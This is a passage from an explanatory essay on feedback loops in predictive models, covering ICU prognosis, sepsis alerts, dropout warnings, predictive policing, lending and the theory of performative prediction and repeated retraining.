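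According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, official guidance does not yet adequately address this problem. They found that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency on monitoring AI in medicine centres on predictive performance. They want hospitals to pay more attention to changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, ideally with a randomised trial in which only some caregivers have access to the model.

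### A survival cutoff for ECMO

The radiotherapy example involves a single model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) adds retraining, using ECMO as its example. In ECMO, a machine puts oxygen into a patient's blood outside the body. ECMO can save people whose lungs have failed, but it is expensive and often causes complications. A hospital might therefore decide not to offer it to anyone whose chance of survival is below 10%.

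In the example, a model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital uses the model and refuses ECMO to such patients, who die. It then retrains the model on these records, and the model now predicts a 0% chance.

Balcarcel and colleagues' figures are hypothetical, so they are not evidence that any hospital has done this. The drop to 0% also assumes that every patient without ECMO dies. But the patients would be excluded even without this drop, because 9% was already below the cutoff. Retraining makes the exclusion look better justified. A doctor might have questioned a prediction of 9% because it was so close to the cutoff, but 0% looks like proof that treatment is futile.

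Using the model could also hide medical progress. If ECMO improved enough to save more transplant patients, the hospital could not learn this from its own records, because it would not be giving those patients ECMO.

### Life support after cardiac arrest

The best real-world evidence on this kind of loop comes from patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. It concerns doctors' judgements rather than AI, but the same records could be used to train a model. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022 to estimate how many of those who died might have recovered.

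Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died in circumstances that left it unclear whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have withheld some treatments from them too.

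Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts to review the uncertain cases, in groups of three or four. Each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did.

A 1% chance is a low threshold, and the median estimate was below it. At least one expert gave the patient a 10% or better chance in 14.2% of cases, and all of the experts did in only 18 of the 1,431. If the experts are right, most of these patients, like Avery, would have died anyway, but some, like Blake, would not have.

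Nobody can check these estimates, because the patients are dead. The experts may have been too pessimistic, because they knew how each patient had died and had gained their own experience without finding out whether similar patients would have recovered. But when Elmer and colleagues mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes, the experts gave them high chances of recovery.

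The records alone can't show how many of the 1,431 could have recovered. The share of patients with a good outcome would be 26% if none of them could have and 86% if all of them could have. The true share is probably much closer to 26%, but researchers who treat every one of these deaths as a correct prediction are assuming that the doctors were never wrong.

Studies of patients who stayed on life support are more reassuring. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after their cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome.

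Single tests sometimes gave false alarms. In the first week, five of the 29 tested patients who went on to do well had absent pupil and corneal reflexes, which doctors count as a bad sign. By two weeks, it was one in 33. No patient with two or more bad signs within two weeks did well. But so few patients did well that the study could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of a few per cent.

Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients with poor outcomes, which makes it less likely that many of them would have recovered. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* similarly reports that some patients stayed on life support despite poor test results and that none of them made an unexpected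 late recovery.

The loop is therefore most worrying when doctors decide early or on weak evidence. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. In Elmer and colleagues' study, a quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook came within 37 hours. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. A model trained on those deaths will treat the doctors' uncertain guesses as confirmed outcomes.

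### When a helpful model seems to be failing

Many medical predictions are supposed to be self-defeating, meaning that people act on them to prevent the predicted outcome. Mertens gives the example of a woman who has her breasts removed after a genetic test shows that she has a high risk of breast cancer.

The same success can make a model look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is likely to have a drop in blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk, and because of the treatment only 20 of them have the drop. Someone who compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk threefold, and a more effective treatment would make the apparent error larger.

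The AUC can mislead in the same way. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital had at first treated nobody, then used its model to find and treat the patients with the worst outlook. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours would rise from 20% to 40% and the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.65, the reverse of the earlier changes. If the hospital judged the model by its AUC, it would stop using it, and twenty more patients in every 100 with fast-growing tumours would die.

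To interpret a change in AUC, an evaluator therefore needs to know whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. In the simple setting of the theorem, only one group's treatment changes. If the AUC rises, either the group with the better outlook has improved or the other group has got worse, and the evaluator can tell which from the old policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using this to look for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper trial.

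A low AUC might mean that a model works badly in new hospitals, or that staff are acting on its warnings and preventing what it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that the second possibility could change how we read some disappointing results, such as a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model. To help tell the two explanations apart, they recommend measuring how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If clinicians mostly ignore it, treatment prompted by its warnings can't explain the low AUC.

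Retraining a model after this kind of success can be dangerous. In the sepsis example, a new model trained on the treated patients would estimate their risk at only 20%. If staff concluded that the patients no longer needed fluids and steroids, the drops in blood pressure would return.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin's schools

A prediction can also be accurate and have little effect on whether its outcome happens. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted whether middle-school pupils would graduate from high school on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list twice a year that marked each pupil green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk. The department hoped that schools would help the high-risk pupils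 and so prevent the outcome it had predicted for them.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data and found that it was good at ranking pupils by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

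One possible reason is that the scores did not lead to much action. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a pupil's results does not improve them unless somebody then provides something like tutoring or money. Wisconsin gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). In Mertens's terms, the predictions may have had credibility but little employment.

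Another possible reason is that individual scores added little to what the state already knew. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that Wisconsin is so segregated that data on whole schools or districts would predict dropout just as reliably. Such data would also make it clearer what the state should do, such as spending more on schools where many pupils drop out. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this holds even if individual predictions are highly accurate and schools have effective ways to help, because dropping out depends heavily on pupils' circumstances.

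The system's accuracy therefore didn't show that it was helping. If schools had used the scores to help most of the pupils marked red avoid the predicted outcome, the predictions would have become less accurate. The state did not systematically record what schools did for these pupils, so researchers can't tell whether the help didn't work or most pupils never got any.

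## Decisions that determine what gets recorded

A prediction can also change an institution's data without changing the outcome. If police officers spend more time in one neighbourhood, they will see and record more offences there, even if its residents break the law no more often than people elsewhere. This is selective recording, where data exist only if a decision caused someone to look, lend, treat or hire. The hospital that refused ECMO to transplant patients had the same problem, because its records could not show how those patients would have done on the machine.

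Researchers have studied selective recording most closely in policing. Some police forces use software to help decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers record can become data for the software's next predictions.

### How a crime gets into the record

Police learn about many crimes from people who report them, and about others because an officer is there to see them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call these reported and discovered incidents. A prediction affects where officers go, and so what they discover, but it doesn't directly affect whether a burglary victim phones the police.

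Crime records are incomplete. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites official US estimates that victims report 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Reporting can also change when crime does not. For example, a reform that makes people trust the police more could raise recorded crime while the number of victims stays the same. For this reason, *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, counts crimes and reports separately. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) warns that a model fitted to crime records may pick up patterns in reporting and police attention as well as in crime.

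Most of the research concerns PredPol, a program that almost 60 American cities were using by 2015, according to Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on each side. For every shift, it marks the boxes with the highest predicted risk, and officers patrol them when they have time. The algorithm comes from the study of earthquakes, where one tremor makes others nearby more likely. For each box,

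predicted rate = background rate + the sum, over past recorded crimes, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here θ is the number of further crimes that each crime is expected to set off, and ω is how quickly this effect fades. The formula uses only recorded crimes. If officers find more crime in a box because they are looking harder, the predicted rate goes up just as it would after a real increase.

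### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues used a simple probability model called a Pólya urn to work out where this could lead. In their model, one police officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds one red ball for every crime on record in A and one black ball for every crime on record in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other area add no balls, because the officer isn't there to see them.

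The proportion of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A tomorrow. Ensign and colleagues' standard for success is that each area's share of patrols should equal its share of crime.

Suppose that A and B have equal crime rates but that 60% of the balls are red, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The officer then goes to A 60% of the time, so on average 60% of the crimes the officer finds are in A. The new data match the old estimate and so don't correct it towards the true figure of 50%.

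The estimate moves around by chance, especially early on, and each lucky find affects later patrols. In the long run it settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, a type of probability curve for numbers between 0 and 1. The starting numbers of red and black balls determine the curve's shape. The crime rate affects only how long the estimate takes to settle.

Starting with 6 red balls and 4 black ones, A's long-run share of patrols averages 60%, but about a third of the time it ends up below 45% or above 75%. Starting with 600 red and 400 black, it ends up between 57% and 63% about 95% of the time. A longer record makes the estimate vary less but doesn't make it more accurate.

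Now suppose that the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and an 11% chance on each visit to B. A has 10/21 of the crime, or 47.6%, and should get the same share of the patrols. If the officer visits both areas equally often, 47.6% of the new balls will be red, which is correct. But if A then gets only 47.6% of the visits, only about 45.2% of the next balls will be red. A's slightly lower crime rate has counted twice, once in how often the officer goes there and again in how likely the officer is to find a crime on each visit. A's share keeps shrinking, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B.

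If the urn started with 100 balls of each colour, though, the officer would have to record roughly 300,000 more crimes before there were twice as many black balls as red ones. At these crime rates, that would take thousands of years.

The drift is much faster when crime rates are further apart and old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using estimated drug crime in the two regions of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. The urn started with 609 balls for one region and 379 for the other, and each day every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing. The first region should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share climbed towards 100%.

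### Adding residents' reports

Reports from residents reach the police even when no officer is nearby. To include them, let w be the weight of discovered crimes in the data and 1 − w the weight of reported ones. If the crime rates are a and b, then A's share of patrols, x, settles where its share of new records is also x:

x = [w·x·a + (1 − w)·a] ÷ [w·x·a + w·(1 − x)·b + (1 − w)·(a + b)]

The terms that begin with w depend on where the officer goes, and the terms that begin with (1 − w) do not. Solving the equation for a few cases gives these results:

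| Crime rates in A and B | Weight of residents' reports | A's share of crime | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | None | 47.6% | 0% |
| 10% and 11% | One tenth | 47.6% | 37.6% |
| 10% and 11% | Half | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| 10% and 30% | Half | 25% | 17.7% |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents the complete runaway. Weighting reports and discovered crimes equally almost removes the error when the two areas have similar crime rates. Some error remains unless the rates are the same or the police ignore discovered crimes. Ensign and colleagues point out that the error is small when the rates are similar, which is also when predictions are least useful to the police.

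### Where real policing differs

All of these results depend on the assumption that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there really is. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and acknowledge considerable evidence against it. Their proposed remedy, which discards some of the crimes discovered in heavily patrolled areas, might also fail if the assumption is false.

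The urn model leaves out deterrence too. If patrols prevent crime, sending more officers to B could reduce the number of crimes recorded there. The model also treats all crimes alike, although a patrol is much more likely to come across drug use than a burglary. And PredPol picks the boxes with the highest scores rather than choosing places at random in proportion to their risk, so a box just below the cutoff gets no extra patrols.

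Some of these differences would strengthen the feedback, and others would weaken or reverse it. The urn model proves that a runaway loop is possible, but we can't use it to estimate how strong the loop is in any particular city.

*A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) tested PredPol's published algorithm on a simulated map of 1,600 squares. In the simulation, crimes occurred completely at random, but police recorded more of them in squares where the algorithm predicted more crime. After 48 simulated days, the records showed clear hot spots, although no square was more dangerous than any other. When patrols raised the recording rate only slightly, the hot spots did not form. When patrols did not affect recording, the algorithm usually correctly identified the crime as random background.

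Chapman and colleagues blame the choice of model for the false hot spots. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that removing the link changed the data but not the model. They suggest that limited police numbers might be responsible, since police can patrol only some squares even if a model ranks them all the same. Either way, the experiment shows that the loop can start without bias in the original records.

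### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used police records to see where PredPol's algorithm would send officers. For a measure of crime that did not come from the police, they combined a national survey of drug use with a simulated population that matched Oakland's. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

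Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated drug use was about the same. The arrest records were already lopsided, so this result does not depend on feedback. To test for feedback, they assumed officers would find 20% more crime in each targeted location and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm's predictions became increasingly concentrated on the places it was already targeting.

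The 20% was an assumption, and no officer acted on these predictions. The survey was also national, so it could have missed local differences in drug use. Akpinar and colleagues report that PredPol says it does not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Lum and Isaac's study is therefore good evidence of what would happen if a force used the algorithm on drug records, but it doesn't show what happened in the cities that bought PredPol.

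### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

If a police force used only crimes that victims reported, it would keep crimes its officers discovered out of the feedback loop. Its data could still be misleading, as Akpinar and colleagues showed with a simulation based on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of victims who had reported the crime to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

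In Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime, the highest rate of any district in the city, but only 13% of those victims had reported it. In Kennedy, 13% of people had been victims, and 28% of them had reported it. That makes about 23 reports per 1,000 residents in Usaquén and 36 in Kennedy, so someone who saw only the police records would conclude that Kennedy was more dangerous.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the crimes that were reported. For each day, they compared the 50 places with the most predicted crime to the 50 that had the most actual crime. The model predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy. A place in Rafael Uribe Uribe, a district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would mark it as a hot spot.

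Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth. But it did not reliably locate the hot spots within a district, because reporting rates might also vary from street to street. Police would need separate surveys of hundreds of small areas to correct for that, and most cities don't even have reporting rates for each district.

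The simulated patrols had no effect on crime or reporting, so this study shows a static bias, not a feedback loop. The bias could become a loop if, for example, people in neglected districts decided that calling the police was pointless. The people harmed here would be crime victims who got too little protection, while the Oakland study was about people who got too much police attention.

Black neighbourhoods do not necessarily report a smaller share of crimes. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which the victim and attacker were both Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations.

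A police force can limit the feedback by choosing which crimes to predict. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh. The researchers were concerned that extra patrols would produce more reports of victimless crime, which would attract more patrols, so they selected hot spots by their predicted number of homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults. Akpinar and colleagues report that officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols of these hot spots. With so few arrests, the patrols had little opportunity to distort the arrest data.

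### Real patrols in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol. The algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days and a crime analyst drew it on the others, without the officers knowing which. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol.

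The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it didn't. Total arrests in each division hardly changed either. But arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, rising from 102 to 208 in the Southwest division. Reported crimes inside the boxes also nearly doubled, so the ratio of arrests to reported crimes stayed about the same, at 10.3% and 10.7%.

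The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not greatly change who was arrested. There were too few arrests inside the boxes to detect a small change there. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches, and they did not test whether arrests were biased under both sets of maps.

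The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who also targeted high-crime places, so it can't show what would have happened without targeting. It also did not measure long-run feedback. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so it would have been hard to separate their effects on later records. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, mostly from victims' reports. If the police had also given it arrest data, the doubling of arrests inside the boxes could have raised its later predictions for those boxes.

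### Hidden boxes in another American city

Jabri compared PredPol's boxes with similar places that officers had not been told to patrol. The study covers an American jurisdiction of more than a million people, which Jabri promised not to name. On 20 November 2019, its police force added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes used to make its daytime map. The software kept calculating the old boxes but stopped showing them to officers. Jabri compared crime in these hidden boxes with crime in the boxes that officers had received before the change, adjusting for each box's crime history and its overlap with the new map.

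When officers received a box, there were about 3 fewer serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, a reduction of nearly 30%. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring boxes. But calls about gunfire rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, a large increase compared with the average of about 0.5. Gunfire itself may not have increased. Jabri suggests that residents may be more likely to report shots when police are nearby, and that officers may call in shots they hear.

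The software used both kinds of data, so the feedback would depend on the type of crime. If patrols prevent burglaries, a box's predicted risk falls and officers go elsewhere. If patrols lead to more calls about gunfire, the predicted risk rises and officers return. Jabri also found weaker evidence that patrols increased recorded traffic incidents. This force did not use traffic data in its predictions, but a force that did would send more patrols in response to the extra incidents.

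Racial disparities in arrests widened in the delivered boxes. Police arrested fewer white people there for serious violent crime, with no matching fall in arrests of Black people. They also seem to have arrested more Black people for traffic incidents, although this evidence is again weaker. Jabri compared boxes that officers received with boxes they didn't, whereas both groups in the Los Angeles trial received boxes, so the two sets of findings don't contradict each other.

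Jabri's design can show the effect of delivering a box to officers, but the force did not track its patrols, so we don't know how long they spent there. Jabri also inferred the feedback from the direction of these effects and did not observe it in later predictions. The original map's selections suggest that patrols did not keep returning to the same few places, which is what happens in the urn model. Of the 1,924 boxes that the map selected at least once in just over nine months, nearly half were on it for fewer than six day shifts, and only about 6% were on it for more than 100.

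### Predictive and hot-spot policing in Baltimore

Police were sending patrols to high-crime areas long before they had PredPol, so it is useful to know whether the software is any worse than the older methods. Semsar and colleagues used a simulation of Baltimore to compare PredPol with two versions of traditional hot-spot mapping, which identifies places where past crimes cluster. One version used the last month of records and the other used a year or more.

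Semsar and colleagues treated the city's real crime records from 2019 as the true pattern of crime and simulated 300 days of patrols. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime, so two officers would detect 75% and four about 94%. In half of the tests, the police also learned of 40% of crimes from residents' reports. Each day's detected and reported crimes went into the data for the next day's patrols. They ran eight scenarios, with different numbers of officers, types of crime and reporting rates.

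Over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in most of them, whether Semsar and colleagues measured each neighbourhood's share of police or compared that share with its share of crime. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month hot-spot method and three under the longer version. PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most measures, although the racial gap in police shares usually grew faster under the one-month method. PredPol might therefore have lost its advantage in a longer simulation, which Semsar and colleagues did not run.

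The direction of the bias depended on the data, so we can't predict which group a feedback loop will affect just by knowing which algorithm a force uses. PredPol increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but when it used all recorded crimes, the trend in most scenarios was towards white neighbourhoods, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Despite that trend, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

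The simulation assumes that Baltimore's records include every crime, that residents report crime equally everywhere, and that patrols don't prevent any crime. Bogotá's survey gives reason to doubt that reporting is equal, and Jabri's results count against the assumption about patrols. The simulation is more useful for comparing how the methods respond to the same data than for forecasting what would happen in Baltimore.

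The designs have different gaps:

| Study | Real patrols? | Did patrol findings feed later predictions? | Measure of true crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac, Oakland | No | Yes, in one test | Survey-based estimate of drug use |
| Akpinar and colleagues, Bogotá | No | No | Simulation based on a victim survey |
| Chapman and colleagues, artificial map | No | Yes | Simulated crimes |
| Brantingham and colleagues, Los Angeles | Yes | Not measured | None |
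| Jabri, unnamed city | Yes, but not tracked | Not measured | None |
| Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore | No | Yes | Police records, treated as complete |

The Oakland, artificial-map and Baltimore simulations model the feedback loop but have to assume how officers behave. The two studies of real officers don't track the loop over time. To observe all of it, researchers would need patrol locations, a series of predictions from the same system and regular surveys of crime victims in small areas.

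### Rejected applicants in lending and hiring

Ensign and colleagues note that lending, hiring and college admissions have the same structure as policing, because the decision determines whose results the institution sees. The gaps in the data can be even larger than in policing. Police receive some reports from areas they don't patrol, but a lender can't observe repayments on a loan it never made.

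Suppose that the invented lender now rejects applicants from any group whose estimated risk of default is above 20%, instead of charging them a higher interest rate. One group's true risk is 10%, but the lender has made only 20 loans to its members. By bad luck, five of those borrowers defaulted, so the estimate is 25%. The lender stops lending to the group and receives no more data about it. Retraining the model on the lender's own records won't correct the estimate.

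A lender that underestimates a group's risk tends to correct the mistake. If the true risk is 25% but the group's first 20 loans suggest 10%, the lender will go on lending to it, see more defaults and raise its estimate. A mistake that counts against applicants can stay in the model indefinitely, because a lender that has stopped lending to a group gets no new repayment data about it. When the true risk is 10%, the chance of five or more defaults in 20 loans is about 4%. A lender with 100 groups like this would wrongly shut out about four of them, even if it had no prejudice against anyone and all its records were correct.

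If a lender's model wrongly rejected applicants who would have repaid, the lender's default figures would not show the harm to them, because those figures cover only people who received loans. The lender might learn about some of these applicants if they borrowed elsewhere, unless all lenders used the same model, which would reject them everywhere.

The lender also has to decide how to treat rejected applicants when it retrains. It can leave them out or fill in their missing outcomes with the old model's estimates, but neither method shows who would have repaid. The first assumes that accepted applicants can stand in for rejected ones, and the second trains the new model on the old one's estimates as though they were facts.

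Other institutions face the same problem. A court can see whether people reoffend only if it releases them, and a welfare agency finds fraud only in the cases it investigates. An employer sees the work only of the people it hires and is unlikely to hear how rejected applicants did in other jobs. If it has only hired graduates, its records can't show whether people without degrees would have done the work just as well. A manager who looks through those records for what successful staff have in common will find that they all have degrees.

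## What repeated retraining settles on

An institution that retrains its model once will usually do it again. Each model changes the data the next one is trained on, so over the years an error in the first model could fade, persist or grow. The outcome depends mostly on the feedback strength, β.

### Retraining as a repeated step

Training a model requires a loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is. A common choice is squared error. If a model predicts a 10% chance that a borrower will default, the loss is 0.81 (0.9 squared) if the borrower defaults and 0.01 (0.1 squared) if the borrower repays. Training searches for the model with the lowest average loss on the data.

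To retrain, the lender uses its current model, collects the resulting data, and replaces the model with whichever one has the lowest average loss on those data. Each model therefore determines the next. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation.

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. An institution can test for one by collecting data while it uses a model, retraining on those data, and checking whether it gets the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never count against it, even if a better model exists.

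### Two groups of borrowers

Hardt begins with the simple case in which an outcome equals a stable signal, s, plus β times the prediction. For a group of similar people, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the group's average outcome. So the retrained model predicts whatever average the current model produced:

next prediction = s + β × current prediction

At a stable point, the next prediction equals the current one. If we call that prediction f, then f = s + βf, so f = s/(1 − β). If β is between 0 and 1, each round of retraining brings the prediction closer to the stable point, multiplying the remaining distance by β.

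Suppose that 4% of the invented lender's borrowers in each group would default at the ordinary interest rate, so s is 4% for everyone. For the first group, β is 0.6. The lender starts with a false estimate of 20% for this group and charges a rate to match, and 16% of the group's borrowers default (4% + 0.6 × 20%). The retrained model predicts 16%, so the lender lowers the rate, and 13.6% default.

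The second group has fewer alternatives to expensive credit. Its members can't switch to a cheaper loan when they can't keep up with a high rate, so their β is 0.8. The lender's estimate for them starts at 10%.

| Round of retraining | First group (β = 0.6) | Second group (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 12% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 16.7% |
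| 10 | 10.1% | 18.9% |
| Long run | 10% | 20% |

The first group would have ended at a 10% default rate from any starting estimate, so the error in its initial estimate no longer matters. But 10% is still two and a half times the default rate at ordinary interest. For every 1,000 borrowers, the lender's use of the model causes 60 additional defaults in the first group and 160 in the second.

Without the model, the two groups have the same risk. They differ only in how badly a high interest rate hurts them. With the final model in use, 10% of the first group and 20% of the second default, so the model is calibrated for both. An auditor might therefore wrongly conclude that the second group is naturally twice as risky.

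The long-run rate is very sensitive to β when β is close to 1. If the second group's β were 0.9, its default rate would settle at 40%.

### Estimating the feedback from three models

Hardt shows that a lender could work out β from three consecutive models. The second group's first three estimates are 10%, 12% and 13.6%. The estimate rises by 2 points and then by 1.6, so β is 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8. The stable signal is then 12% − 0.8 × 10% = 4%. With these two numbers, the lender could calculate the stable point, 20%, before reaching it. It could also see that most defaults at that point would come from its own rates.

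The method assumes nothing else changes between rounds, so a small disturbance can make its results badly wrong. Suppose a recession adds one percentage point to the first group's defaults just before the second retraining. The estimates are then 20%, 16% and 14.6%, and the same calculation gives β = 0.35 and a stable signal of 9%. The lender would blame the borrowers for more than half of the defaults that its own rates had caused.

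The method also stops working once the model has settled, because all three models are then the same. Both changes are zero, so the lender can't divide one by the other. A lender that first checks for feedback after years of retraining may therefore find no sign of it in the sequence of models.

### When predictions do not settle

If s is 0 and β is 1, each prediction equals the previous one, so the starting error persists. A lender whose model first predicts 20% default will see 20% default for as long as it uses the model, and one whose model first predicts 5% will see 5%. On average, the urn model of policing behaves the same way when two areas have equal crime rates.

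If s is 4% and β is 1, there is no stable point. The estimate rises by four percentage points every round until it approaches 100%, where the equation can no longer hold. If β is 1.5 instead, the formula gives a stable point of −8%, which is not a possible risk.

Self-defeating predictions have a negative β, which makes retraining overshoot. Suppose 60% of a hospital's sepsis patients would have a drop in blood pressure without treatment, and β is −0.5. When the model predicts 60%, staff treat enough patients to cut the rate to 30%. The retrained model predicts 30%, staff treat fewer patients, and the rate rises to 45%. The next predictions are 45%, 37.5% and 41.3%, and they eventually settle at 40%. If β were −1, the predictions would alternate between 60% and 0% indefinitely.

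### The general condition for settling

Most real models have many parameters, and changing one of them can affect many people's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues found a condition for these models that depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit.
- Smoothness, k, limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss.
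- Curvature, γ, is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

They proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ρ = ε × k ÷ γ < 1

In their paper, β stands for smoothness, not feedback strength. Curvature matters because retraining minimizes the loss. If the loss is shaped like a steep valley, a small change in the data hardly moves the lowest point, but if the valley is almost flat, the same change can move it a long way. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most ρ, so if ρ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. For the lender's simple equation with squared error, ρ is the size of the feedback strength, our β.

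Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. One of their counterexamples uses a threshold. Suppose, similarly, that a school tutors pupils whose predicted risk of failing is at least 50%, and that pupils pass if they are tutored and fail otherwise. If the model predicts 100% for everyone, the school tutors them all and nobody fails. The retrained model predicts 0%, so the school tutors nobody and everyone fails. The next model predicts 100% again, and the cycle never ends.

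Thresholds are common in schools and hospitals. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Computing a stable point directly may not be possible either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method works for every such case.

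An institution can avoid these problems by switching at random between several models. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), Farina and Perdomo proved that however the predictions affect the data, some mixture of models is always stable, meaning that no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produced. They also showed that many ordinary training methods lead to such mixtures. Their other paper gives a way to reach a stable mixture with far fewer deployments, but the number needed still grows with the number of parameters, so the method may be feasible for a credit score with 20 parameters but not for a model with millions.

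A stable mixture may not be good, though. The school could use a model that predicts 50% half of the time and one that predicts just under 50% the rest of the time. It would then tutor about half of its pupils, and the others would fail. On those data no single model would do noticeably better, so the mixture is practically stable. But tutoring everyone would have prevented all the failures.

### A stable model and the best model

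Researchers call a model performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data it produces. A stable model only has to have a lower loss than other models on the data that the stable model produces. The lender example shows how different the two can be.

At the first group's stable point, the model predicts a 10% default rate, 10% of borrowers default, and the average squared error is 0.09. If a model predicted 0% for everyone, the lender would charge the ordinary rate, only 4% would default, and the error would be 0.04. This model is badly calibrated, but it has less than half the error and causes none of the additional defaults.

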